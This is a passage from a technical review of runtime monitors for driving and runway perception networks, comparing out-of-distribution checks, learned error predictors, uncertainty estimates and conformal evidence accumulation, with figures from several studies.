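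The two sides agree more than the title of Guérin's paper suggests. Guérin and colleagues also recommend including unfamiliar images when testing how well a monitor detects errors, and note that papers on error detection rarely do so. The two sides still disagree about whether it should count against a monitor when it rejects an answer that the model got right by luck.

### Both goals on the same runway images

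Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that precision and recall treat every mistake as equally hazardous, whereas a monitor should ideally intervene only for hazardous ones. The paper therefore measures how much its monitor improves safety and how much it reduces availability.

Dario and colleagues used the same kind of accounting in 2026 to compare monitors on a runway detector for aircraft. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. Their OOD monitor checked four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected it if any was extreme compared with the training images. Their error monitor put boxes around the detector's final-layer outputs for correct training detections. Neither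 monitor maps an embedding in the sense used here, but the first is designed to detect unfamiliar images and the second to detect the model's errors.

The experiment used 2,212 synthetic test images, which were then altered in 15 ways. Each cell in the table below gives the share of images the monitor rejected, followed by the share of errors it caught. If the monitor rejected images at random, the two shares would be equal on average.

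| Test images | Detector's error rate | Image properties (OOD) | Output boxes (errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% / 20% | 11% / 20% |
| Slightly brighter | 28% | 81% / 85% | 15% / 23% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% / 76% | 14% / 22% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% / 16% | 17% / 16% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 13% / 6% |

On unaltered images, the OOD monitor was hardly better than chance, while the boxes caught the same share of errors with about half the rejections. With severe noise, the OOD monitor rejected everything, which is sensible when 82% of the outputs are wrong. The boxes did worse than chance, probably because they check the outputs for each runway the detector finds and so have nothing to check when noise hides the runway completely.

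Within any one row, the OOD monitor does little to separate errors from correct answers. It is useful for separating good conditions from bad ones. If 90% of the images were unaltered and 10% had severe noise, it would reject 27% of all images and catch 45% of the errors. The boxes would reject 11% and catch 15%. This approach fails on frosted blur, which nearly doubled the error rate but changed the four chosen properties so little that the monitor rejected no more images than before.

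Dario and colleagues recommend using both monitors in sequence, after a check that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain. On unaltered images, the three checks together caught 48% of the errors, but they also rejected images that the detector had got right, amounting to 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider that loss of availability too high for a safety-critical system.

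## Predicting the errors of driving perception directly

The error monitor in the runway experiment drew its boxes around correct detections only. Engineers can also use the mistakes: they run a trained perception model on labelled scenes, note where it fails, and train a second network to predict those failures from signals available on the road.

Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a survey from the University of Warwick, use the word "introspection" for any runtime check on a perception model. They sort the methods into four families:

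- Confidence-based methods rely on the model's own confidence, often after recalibrating it or averaging over several networks.
- Performance-based methods train an estimator to predict how well the model is doing on the current input.
- Inconsistency-based methods compare two sources, such as an object detector and an object tracker, and treat disagreement as a sign of error.
- Experience-based methods look up stored records. One of them lets a robot drive itself only in places where it has been reliable before. The survey also puts stored activation patterns and class boxes here, and an embedding map would fit too.

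Most trained error predictors belong to the performance-based family. An early version for classifiers learned to predict from the classifier's last-layer output whether its answer was right. For segmentation, a second network marked the pixels that the first had probably mislabelled. For object detection, *Per Frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection* (Rahman, 2021) summarised the detector's internal activations by their mean, maximum and standard deviation. A small network used these statistics to predict whether the detector's mean average precision (mAP) on the frame was high enough, and raised an alarm if it wasn't.

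### From past mistakes to an alarm

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, set out the training procedure in four stages.

1. Divide the labelled driving images into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and train the detector on the first part.
2. Run the finished detector on the other two parts. For each image, save the activations and a label, "error" or "no error".
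3. Train the monitor on the activations and labels from the validation images.
4. Evaluate it on the test images.

Like an embedding map, the monitor needs the validation images because a detector makes too few mistakes on the images it trained on. Yatbaz and colleagues took the activations from the last layer of the backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image. They set the weakest activations to zero and passed the rest to a ResNet-18, which learned to separate the two labels. On Berkeley Deep Drive, the share of errors this monitor missed was 9 to 17 percentage points lower than with earlier methods.

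#### What counts as a failure

In that study, a frame counted as an error if the detector's mAP on it was below 50 out of 100. This label can hide a dangerous miss. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, give the example of a scene with one pedestrian and many vehicles. If the detector finds the pedestrian and most of the vehicles, the frame can count as "no error" even if a missed vehicle is directly ahead. Their paper therefore labels a frame as an error if the detector misses any object.

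The stricter label makes errors much more common. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) applied it to cars and people anywhere in a camera image. With the detector Faster R-CNN on Berkeley Deep Drive, its monitor caught 97% of the frames with errors, and its F1 score of 0.81 implies that about 31% of its alarms were false. These results are less impressive than they sound because so many frames must have contained a missed object. A car couldn't brake for every such frame, and many of the missed objects were presumably distant or irrelevant.

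#### Which activations go in

Keser and Knoll averaged the features from each of the backbone's four stages over the image, and the monitor learned how much weight to give each stage. The table shows the AUROC for finding error frames. All three monitors learned from the same labels.

| Detector and images | Confidence scores only | Last stage only | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
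| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, Berkeley Deep Drive | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, Berkeley Deep Drive | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

Using all the stages helped everywhere, but on Berkeley Deep Drive, the larger and more varied dataset, it beat plain confidence scores by less than 0.02. The learned weights also differed between datasets, with the second stage getting half of the weight on KITTI and the third getting two thirds on Berkeley Deep Drive. A monitor tuned on one set of roads may therefore rely on the wrong stage on another.

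### Why missed objects are harder to flag

When a detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, it produces a box with a position, a class and a confidence. A monitor can score that box by checking its confidence or comparing the features inside it with those of real pedestrians. But when a detector misses a pedestrian, there may be no box to score. Sometimes the detector proposed a low-confidence box and discarded it, which leaves a trace, but often it proposed nothing.

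The simplest methods fail to detect missed objects because they rely on confidence scores, which describe only the objects that the detector found. High confidence in nine detected cars does not show whether the detector missed a cyclist. The monitor has to infer from the features of the whole frame that something is probably missing, and averaging those features makes small objects hard to detect.

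One way around this, described in the Warwick survey, is to train a second network on objects the detector missed and use it to find similar ones in new images. This works with any detector because it needs only the image. However, the second network does much the same job as the detector, adds a similar amount of computation, and may miss the same people.

Segmentation networks have less of a problem here, because a missed pedestrian still has pixels, wrongly labelled "road", whose labels a monitor can score.

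#### A monitor for lidar

Lidar scans a car's surroundings with lasers and records them as a cloud of points. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for CenterPoint, a network that detects objects in these clouds. They used nuScenes, which contains 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each. They counted a frame as an error if CenterPoint missed a road user within 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15%) were errors.

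For each feature channel, the monitor records the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles over the whole scene. Three layers together give 3,200 numbers. A small network takes these summaries and returns the probability of a missed object. The best version uses two layers and the last four frames.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence in the frame | 0.436 | 96% |
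| Nearest-neighbour distance, three layers | 0.617 | 87% |
| Trained network, three layers, one frame | 0.679 | 83% |
| Trained network, two layers, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

The second and third rows use the same 3,200 numbers, so familiarity and error prediction can be compared directly. The distance measures how far a frame is from training frames without errors. The trained network has also learned from frames with errors, but the labels help only a little.

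Confidence did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually has a high score.

Even the best monitor is far from usable on its own. To catch 95% of the error frames, it has to raise an alarm on about 4,740 of the 6,019 frames, and only 18% of those alarms are justified, compared with 15% if it raised an alarm on every frame. To catch half of the errors, it raises about 1,680 alarms, of which 27% are justified. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the best pair of layers was identified by comparing all seven combinations on the test set. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor only as one source of evidence among several. Its trained part is fast, however, taking 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

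### Knowledge-guided failure prediction

KGFP, the monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026), predicts only whether a detector has missed a person, the class that matters most. It compares the detector's features with those of a foundation model trained on broader data, on the theory that the detector is reliable when the two agree.

KGFP processes an image as follows.

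1. The detector, YOLOv8, runs as usual. KGFP copies its internal features at three resolutions, which serve to find small, medium and large objects.
2. The foundation model DINO processes the same image and returns an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. Attention layers, which let one set of features draw on another, merge the three resolutions and mix in information from the DINO embedding.
4. A small network compresses the merged features to a vector u of 64 numbers. Another compresses the DINO embedding to a vector v of the same length.
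5. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them, s = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).
6. If s is below a threshold, KGFP rejects the image.

In training, an image is "unsafe" if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it, and KGFP uses (1 − s)/2 as the predicted probability that an image is unsafe. Training leaves YOLOv8 and DINO unchanged and adjusts the layers in between until u and v point the same way for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. KGFP therefore learns the agreement between the two networks from labelled failures, and this agreement isn't present in the original embeddings.

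Zimmermann and colleagues chose the angle because two random vectors with 64 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular. Random vectors practically never reach the threshold of 0.843. They argue that an input strange to either network will make the vectors diverge, so KGFP will reject it by default. But the vectors for a strange image aren't random, because they come from trained networks, which are prone to feature collapse.

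#### Results on familiar images

Zimmermann and colleagues used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, not a driving dataset. They used 64,115 images with people for training and validation and 2,693 for testing. YOLOv8 had been trained on the same training images, so KGFP learned from the mistakes a detector makes on images it was trained on, which the four-stage procedure avoids doing. Neither model had been trained on the test images.

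KGFP's threshold was set to reject 5% of the safe validation images. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the test images, compared with 84.5% in the images that KGFP accepted.

Some of that improvement comes from setting aside difficult images, and the measure doesn't count the people in them. The two percentages imply that the rejected images contained at least 24% of all the people, even if YOLOv8 missed everyone in them. If it found half of them, which seems more realistic, the share was about 59%. On a busy street, a car with this monitor might spend much of its time without an accepted image.

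#### Comparison with OOD scores

Zimmermann and colleagues applied three OOD scores to YOLOv8's features, using only safe images to define what was familiar. The first measures the distance to the nearest neighbours, the second (ViM) is used here to measure the distance from a fitted plane, and the third (GRAM) checks whether correlations between features stay within the ranges seen in training. On ordinary photographs, all three were poor at separating safe from unsafe images, with AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, compared with 0.929 for KGFP. YOLOv8 found at most 65.5% of the people in the images these three scores accepted.

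This is what one would expect if most of YOLOv8's misses are small or half-hidden people in perfectly familiar scenes. It is also an uneven contest, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because KGFP learned from labelled failures and the OOD scores did not. They therefore trained two other monitors on the same labels:

- A classifier that used only the DINO embedding reached 69.1%. DINO can tell that a scene is difficult, but it has no information about what YOLOv8 did with it.
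- A version of KGFP with an ordinary classifier in place of the angle reached 83.7%, so the angle itself added less than one point.

The experiments did not include a monitor trained on the same labels with YOLOv8's features alone, so they don't show how much the foundation model adds. Most of the gain over the OOD scores could come from the labels. The choice of foundation model made little difference. DINO, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP all reached between 84.4% and 85.1%, a spread of 0.7 points, and DINO's own result varied by 0.6 points between two of the published comparisons.

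The foundation model also accounts for most of the computation. DINO has 86 million parameters, while KGFP's trained layers have 2.6 million. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest running the check only on some frames of a video.

### Estimating errors by repeating the calculation

Uncertainty methods need neither labelled failures nor a map of the training data. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) is a typical example from before the current foundation models. It uses dropout, which sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero. Developers normally use dropout only in training, but Vogt and colleagues added it to an already trained network and ran each image through several times. Each pass uses a slightly different network, and disagreement between the passes indicates that the prediction is uncertain.

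They applied this to a segmentation network. For each pixel, they counted how many of the n passes chose each class. If class i received v_i votes, the uncertainty is

u = 1 − exp(v_max / n) / Σ exp(v_i / n),

where v_max is the largest count and the sum covers only the classes with at least one vote. With five passes, u is 0 if all of them agree, 0.35 if one disagrees, and 0.8 if each chooses a different class. The average over all the pixels is the uncertainty of the frame.

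Vogt and colleagues trained one network only on daytime images from Berkeley Deep Drive and another only on images taken in clear weather. They compared each frame's estimated uncertainty with its true error using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the frames in the same order. For the daytime network, the correlation was 0.68 on daytime images and 0.77 at night. For the clear-weather network, it was 0.74 in clear weather, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. The estimate therefore ranked images by error about as well in conditions missing from the training data as in familiar ones.

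A rank correlation within each condition doesn't show that an uncertainty of, say, 0.1 means the same error rate by day and by night, and an alarm with a fixed threshold depends on that. Because rank correlation doesn't measure scale, correlations below 1 also don't show that the method underestimates the error, although Vogt and colleagues interpret them that way. The passes can also agree on a wrong answer. If all five versions of the network label a dark pedestrian as road, the uncertainty there is zero.

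For a camera that records 30 frames a second, five dropout passes per frame add 150 passes a second to the 30 required for the normal output. Vogt and colleagues reduced this by making one dropout pass per frame and comparing consecutive frames, although movement between the frames then adds to the uncertainty. They also found that the network's error was 0.21 both without dropout and at the 20% dropout rate they used. The dropout pass can therefore also supply the normal output, which reduces the total to 30 passes a second.

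### When the monitor meets the same shift

An error predictor is also a trained network, and its training images usually come from the same streets and cameras as the detector's. A car that leaves the detector's training domain is therefore likely to have left the error predictor's as well.

Suppose a monitor learns to predict a detector's errors from daytime frames. Missed objects are most common in crowded scenes, so the monitor may treat crowding as the main warning sign. This rule is correct by day but doesn't hold at night. If the detector misses a single pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit country road, the monitor still reports a low risk because the features indicate an almost empty scene.

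Most of the studies above can't show how often this happens, because their test images come from the same collection as the training images. Keser and Knoll, for example, used two collections but trained and tested a separate monitor on each. The clearest figures come from Zimmermann and colleagues, who tested KGFP on COCO-O without retraining it or changing its threshold. COCO-O shows familiar kinds of object in six unfamiliar forms: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos, and photographs taken in bad weather. The last two columns give the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the accepted images.

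| Monitor | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, COCO-O | People found, COCO | People found, COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| GRAM | 0.525 | 0.524 | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| ViM | 0.533 | 0.662 | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.543 | 0.689 | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| KGFP | 0.929 | 0.803 | 84.5% | 34.2% |

KGFP still ranked images best overall, but it lost a third of its advantage over chance, while two of the three OOD scores became useful for the first time. Under a strong shift, unfamiliar images are the ones the detector gets wrong. Nearest neighbours did better than KGFP on both sketches and handmade objects, and ViM did better on sketches.

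The threshold degraded more on new domains than the ranking did. KGFP cut the share of missed people by 57% on COCO but by an average of only 7% on COCO-O, where YOLOv8 still missed about two thirds of the people in the images that KGFP had accepted as safe. The paper's conclusion states that recall is also 85% on new domains, but its results give 34.2%.

In bad weather, the domain shift most relevant to driving, YOLOv8 detected 66.1% of people without a monitor, 68.3% with a nearest-neighbour monitor and 71.4% with KGFP. The improvement is small, and the detector already performed fairly well without a monitor.

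#### Adding a check on the monitor's own inputs

An embedding map also learns from past mistakes, but it can return "unknown" when an image falls outside the tested regions. The trained monitors here always return a probability, even for inputs unlike anything in their training.

Engineers could add a familiarity check on the features that the monitor uses. The car would then trust a low predicted risk only if those features were close to ones from the monitor's training. Of the methods above, KGFP comes closest to this. It combines an error predictor with a second network's embedding, but it doesn't measure how far that embedding is from familiar ones. Zimmermann and colleagues compared KGFP with distance scores but didn't test the two together.

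Their results suggest that the two would complement each other, because the distances were informative on unfamiliar images but almost useless on familiar ones. Using both would cause more false alarms. If each check independently rejects 5% of safe images, together they reject 9.75%. The additional computation can be small, at least when the monitor already summarises the detector's features, as the lidar monitor does. The distance can then be computed by comparing those summaries with a stored set of training frames, without a second network.

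## From a score per image to a decision in the vehicle

A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images raises a false alarm on the other 5%. A car that checks ten images a second checks 36,000 an hour, so it would have 1,800 false alarms in that hour on roads just like those in its training data. If it also used an error predictor that independently rejected 5% of safe images, it would have 3,510 false alarms an hour.

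A threshold strict enough to make false alarms rare can miss almost all unfamiliar images. Suppose each image's strangeness score is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for familiar images and 2 for unfamiliar ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. A threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images catches 64% of unfamiliar ones. At ten images a second, limiting false alarms to one an hour means rejecting only one familiar image in 36,000, and the monitor then catches just 2% of unfamiliar images. If it averaged ten independent scores before each decision, it would catch 99% at the same false-alarm rate. But successive camera images are far from independent, so the real gain is smaller.

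### Turning scores into evidence

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) combines scores over time and uses conformal anomaly detection, which compares each new score with scores from familiar data.

1. Compute a nonconformity score α for the new image, which measures how strange the image is compared with the training images. Any of the distances in an embedding space would do.
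2. Compare α with the scores of n calibration images, which are familiar images that played no part in building the monitor. The p-value is the share of them that are at least as strange: p = (number of calibration images with α_i ≥ α) / n.
3. Combine N p-values into one number, the martingale: M = ∫ Π ε p_i^(ε−1) dε, where Π multiplies the terms for all N p-values and the integral runs over ε from 0 to 1.
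4. Raise an alarm if M exceeds a threshold.

With a single image, an alarm at p < 0.05 is the usual 95% threshold. The martingale accumulates evidence across images, like the winnings of a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. If ε is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The bets are fair when the images are familiar, because their p-values are then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the multiplier average 1. Integrating over ε removes the need to choose a value for it.

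These are the results for four invented sets of ten p-values:

| p-values | M |
|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.2 |
| One of 0.01, nine of 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Five of 0.01, five of 0.5 | 260 |
| All 0.01 | 180 million |

A single strange image barely changes M, but ten in a row are very strong evidence that the vehicle has left the training domain. If the p-values are independent, M averages 1 on familiar images, so it exceeds a threshold c at most 1/c of the time. An engineer who wants at most one false alarm in 36,000 decisions can set the threshold at 36,000 without knowing how the scores are distributed.

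With the formula in step 2, an image stranger than every calibration image has a p of 0, which makes M infinite and sets off the alarm on its own. The usual remedy is to count the new image as one of the calibration images, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/(n + 1). With 2,040 calibration images, one such p-value and nine of 0.5 give an M of only about 0.9.

### Why neighbouring frames count for less

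Suppose a car on a familiar road is behind a lorry with unusually bright paint, and the view is stranger than 96% of the calibration images, so p is 0.04. In one second, the camera takes ten almost identical images. The monitor counts them as ten separate observations, and M rises to about 9,000. If the images were independent, M would get that high in at most one in 9,000 decisions. When they are identical, it happens in 4% of decisions, because 4% of familiar views have a p-value of 0.04 or less.

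Cai and Koutsoukos recognised that M would keep growing even on familiar roads if it included every image since the start of a drive, so they calculated it over a sliding window of recent images. In 2020 they argued that images within a short window differ mainly by random noise. That argument doesn't help with the lorry, whose ten p-values are all small for the same reason.

In a later version, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) chose the window's length by measuring autocorrelation, which is how closely a score is related to the score a given number of frames later. In their main experiment, it fell below 0.1 for gaps of more than nine frames, so they used a window of ten. Images inside the window are still related, and Cai and Koutsoukos accept that the p-values may not be independent. The 1/c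 limit on false alarms therefore doesn't apply, and they had to find a threshold by experiment.

They also tried to get several p-values from a single image by using a variational autoencoder. This network compresses an image and then reconstructs it with some randomness, so each reconstruction is slightly different. The nonconformity score was the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. In 2020 they described the resulting p-values as independent, but they corrected this in 2022 because all the reconstructions depend on the same input. Ten reconstructions average out the autoencoder's randomness but are still evidence about only one image.

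This version therefore accumulates evidence over time in a separate step:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log M_t − δ)

The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a second threshold, τ. With δ = 6 and τ = 156, if log M stays at 19, S_t grows by 13 per image and the alarm sounds after about 13 images. When log M falls below 6, S_t shrinks back towards zero. In one familiar drive, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly and the p-values dropped, but they recovered once the car had passed the sign.

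### Tests in simulated rain and on recorded roads

The window-based monitor uses its own network, trained to place the embeddings of familiar images close to a fixed centre. An image's nonconformity score is the squared distance of its embedding from that centre. Cai and Koutsoukos tested both monitors in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a car that approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h and had to brake. A network estimated the distance to the vehicle from camera images. It had been trained only on images with light rain, up to 20 on a scale of 100. In some of the test drives, the rain became heavier than that.

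The evaluation also used real recordings from a Ford test vehicle. In these recordings, the training images showed motorways and bridges in cloudy weather, and the unfamiliar images showed residential streets in sunshine. The table gives one setting for each monitor, with ten images or ten reconstructions per decision.

| Test | Monitor | False alarms | Missed | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
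| Simulated rain | Distance from centre | 0 of 108 drives | 0 of 92 | 0.9 s |
| Simulated rain | Reconstruction | 0 of 108 drives | 0 of 92 | 0.9 s |
| Ford recordings | Distance from centre | 0 of 50 drives | 0 of 50 | 1.8 s |
| Ford recordings | Reconstruction | 0 of 50 drives | 0 of 50 | 1.7 s |

These results are good, but the drives were short. A simulated drive lasts about seven seconds, so the 108 familiar ones total about 13 minutes. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 14 an hour at 95% confidence. The 50 familiar Ford drives total less than 17 minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for settings that gave few false alarms and short delays, apparently on the same drives, which makes the figures optimistic.

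At 97 km/h, a car travels about 24 metres in 0.9 seconds. Some of that delay is harmless, because the rain increased gradually and the distance estimates were still accurate when the rain first passed 20. In one drive, the error in those estimates later grew to almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped vehicle. The experiments ended each drive when an alarm sounded, so they don't show whether an alarm would have prevented the crash.

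Cai and Koutsoukos weighted each part of the image by its influence on the perception network's output, to make the alarm depend more on the network. This increased the reconstruction monitor's delay from 18.7 to 23.4 frames. They consider the later alarm more consistent with the network's errors, since slightly heavier rain barely affected the network's estimates.

Another experiment shows that an alarm does not always mean the vehicle is in danger. Cai and Koutsoukos painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead a network that steers directly from camera images. Their monitors detected all 105 attacks, but only 69 caused a crash. They leave it to future research to distinguish the attacks that cause crashes from those that do not.

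The distance monitor took about 2.4 milliseconds per image, well within the 50 milliseconds available before the next frame. The reconstruction monitor took over 30 milliseconds. A nearest-neighbour search took two seconds, but it compared raw pixels, and embeddings contain far fewer numbers.

### A perfect score on synthetic streets

Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, report 100% correct detection of whether images come from inside the training domain. They trained a segmentation network on 2,392 images of dawn from Synthia, a collection of computer-generated street scenes. They then froze the network and trained an extra decoder to reconstruct each image from the network's internal features, expecting unfamiliar images to be harder to reconstruct. They measured the quality of the reconstruction by the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

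PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. A higher value means a better reconstruction.

The test set had 1,775 dawn images from other drives and 13,921 images of ten other conditions, including night, fog, rain and summer. Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22 decibels and most of the others between 13 and 20, so single images often fell in the overlap. When Sämann and Gross averaged the score over 50 consecutive images, the overlap disappeared, which produced the 100% result.

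The separation that Sämann and Gross report rests on few independent observations. The dawn images come from two drives and make only 35 averages over separate groups of 50. Even if all 35 were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%, or about 30 false alarms an hour with one decision every ten seconds. Sämann and Gross also show only that some threshold separates their two sets of images, because they didn't choose a threshold on one set of drives and test it on another.

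At five images per second, collecting 50 takes ten seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres. Sämann and Gross expect a higher frame rate to shorten the wait, but the gain may be small because images taken closer together are also more alike. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation decays exponentially with the time between images, an average over 50 images is about as reliable as an average over three independent ones.

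Each test drive also stays in one condition, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly the score responds when a car enters fog. The experiment doesn't include new kinds of object either. An obstacle visible for one second would affect only five of the 50 images, and the average could hide it.

Finally, the score is a weak indicator of how well the network is doing. Segmentation was much worse outside the training domain, as expected. But accuracy barely increased with PSNR among the dawn images, and it decreased slightly with PSNR among the others. The method can help detect a lasting change of conditions, but it can't predict the failure rate.

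### Monitoring the histories of tracked objects

A car tracks objects over time and plans its route around them, rather than acting on single images. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the tracks instead of the images. Each track lists an object's positions, speeds and headings, recorded twice a second for at least four seconds.

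JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a way to train a network without labels. Fertig and colleagues hide four time steps of a track and train the network to predict the embeddings of the hidden steps from the rest. The trained network produces 32 numbers for each time step. The monitor takes the maximum of each number over time, then uses a standard outlier detector to compare these 32 maxima with those from normal tracks.

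They trained the network on 18,253 tracks from the nuScenes recordings. No public collection has labelled errors of this kind, so they made their own by adding about 5 metres per second to an object's speed at one time step in copies of 3,841 test tracks. The angle-based detector in the table measures the directions from a point to the other points. For an outlier, most of these directions are similar.

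| Input and detector | AUROC | Errors caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tracks, angles | 0.594 | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| Raw tracks, Gaussian mixture | 0.698 | 14.8% | 28.5% |
| Embeddings, Gaussian mixture | 0.791 | 11.4% | 38.8% |
| Embeddings, angles | 0.877 | 23.4% | 52.9% |

The embeddings usually help, although the Gaussian mixture did slightly better on raw tracks at the strictest threshold. To catch 95% of the errors, the angle-based detector would have to flag 53% of normal tracks. Fertig and colleagues call this rate FPR95, but their convention is the reverse of the one used here.

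Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a car in traffic. The recordings contain at least 22 tracks per 20-second drive, or about 4,000 an hour, so a 1% rate would produce about 40 false alarms an hour. If one track in 1,000 had a speed error, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. The artificial errors may also be easy to find without embeddings. A jump of 5 m/s within half a second implies an acceleration of about 10 m/s², roughly that of a falling object, which a simple limit on acceleration might catch. The study didn't compare the embeddings with such a limit.

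A track exists only if the detector found the object, so this monitor can't reveal a pedestrian the detector missed completely. It could reveal errors that an image check would overlook, such as an impossible speed assigned to a familiar-looking car. Fertig and colleagues intend it to flag tracks for engineers to study later, and it doesn't intervene in the driving.

### Checks in series

Dario and colleagues put three checks in series for their runway detector. The order follows from the information each check needs:

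1. The check on the operational design domain (ODD) uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which navigation sensors can supply. It accepts an image only if the aircraft is within an approach cone, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and with a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way.
2. The OOD check looks only at brightness and three other properties of the image. Like the ODD check, it can reject an image before the detector runs.
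3. The model-scope check, which uses boxes around the detector's outputs, has to come last.

The table shows the results on unaltered test images. The first three columns are shares of all images, and the last is the detector's error rate on the images the checks accepted.

| Checks | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
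| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three checks find mostly different errors, and together they cut the share of images with an undetected error almost in half. But they do so largely by rejecting 41% of all images. Among the images that remain, the error rate falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Adding the OOD check to the other two doesn't lower that rate on these images, although it was very useful when images were noisy or too bright.

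It is slightly unfair to count every rejected correct output against the ODD check, because the system isn't supposed to operate outside the approach cone. Rejecting images from outside it is right even if the detector finds the runway. The check is incomplete, however, because the dataset has no information about weather. A car could make similar checks with its map, its location and a rain sensor, none of which depends on how a vision network represents the scene.

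Dario and colleagues judged each image separately. A real landing approach produces a sequence of images, and if the checks reject two in five, the aircraft needs a rule for when the rejections justify abandoning the landing. The methods for accumulating evidence could supply that rule if they account for the similarity between successive images.

### What the vehicle can do with an alarm

The mildest response is to give the camera less weight and rely more on lidar, radar or another network. Sämann and Gross suggest a backup with different training data or a different kind of sensor, because a vehicle that has left one network's training domain may also have left that of a second network trained on the same streets.

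Slowing down reduces the harm from a late detection. If an alarm takes one second and the car then brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs about 76 metres to stop from 100 km/h, but only 26 metres from 50 km/h. The car can also slow down while it gathers more evidence, and speed up again if the alarm was false.

Cai and Koutsoukos mention human supervision and a switch to a different control system as possible responses to a detection. Handing control to a person requires someone who is ready to take it, and a robotaxi has no driver. When there is a driver, they need time to understand the situation, so a handover suits a gradual change, such as thickening fog, better than an obstacle two seconds ahead.

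Stopping is the last resort, and it carries its own risks. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock (International Business Times UK, *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, 2026). A car that stops in a motorway lane because of a false alarm could cause the kind of collision the monitor is meant to prevent.

A false alarm does much more harm when it triggers some responses than others, so one threshold can't serve them all. At ten images a second, one false alarm every ten minutes is one per 6,000 images, which might be acceptable if the car responds only by giving its camera less weight. One false stop per 1,000 hours is one per 36 million images. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor achieves this, engineers would need about 3,000 hours of familiar driving without a single false stop. Stopping is drastic enough that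 requiring confirmation from another source would be sensible.

An embedding map can help the car choose a response, because it distinguishes regions with a high failure rate from untested regions. If recent images fall where the network often misses pedestrians, the car has a specific reason to rely on another sensor. If they fall outside every tested region, the network's performance is unknown, and slowing down is a reasonable precaution. Nobody appears to have tested such a policy with O'Brien's map.

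Hodge and colleagues recommend that, before deployment, developers prepare an update strategy that sets out the immediate action for each alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause. After the drive, the fix depends on the cause. If the car was within its ODD but the training data didn't cover the conditions, engineers can collect more data. If the data were adequate but the network failed to learn from them, engineers need to change the training. If the car had left its ODD, they need to find out why it was still driving itself, because the safety guarantees no longer applied.

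### Safety standards

ISO 21448 is an international standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It covers hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, for instance because a perception system can't cope with a situation its designers didn't foresee. According to Fertig and colleagues, it separates known risks from unknown ones and prescribes monitoring vehicles in service to find hazardous situations that testing missed.

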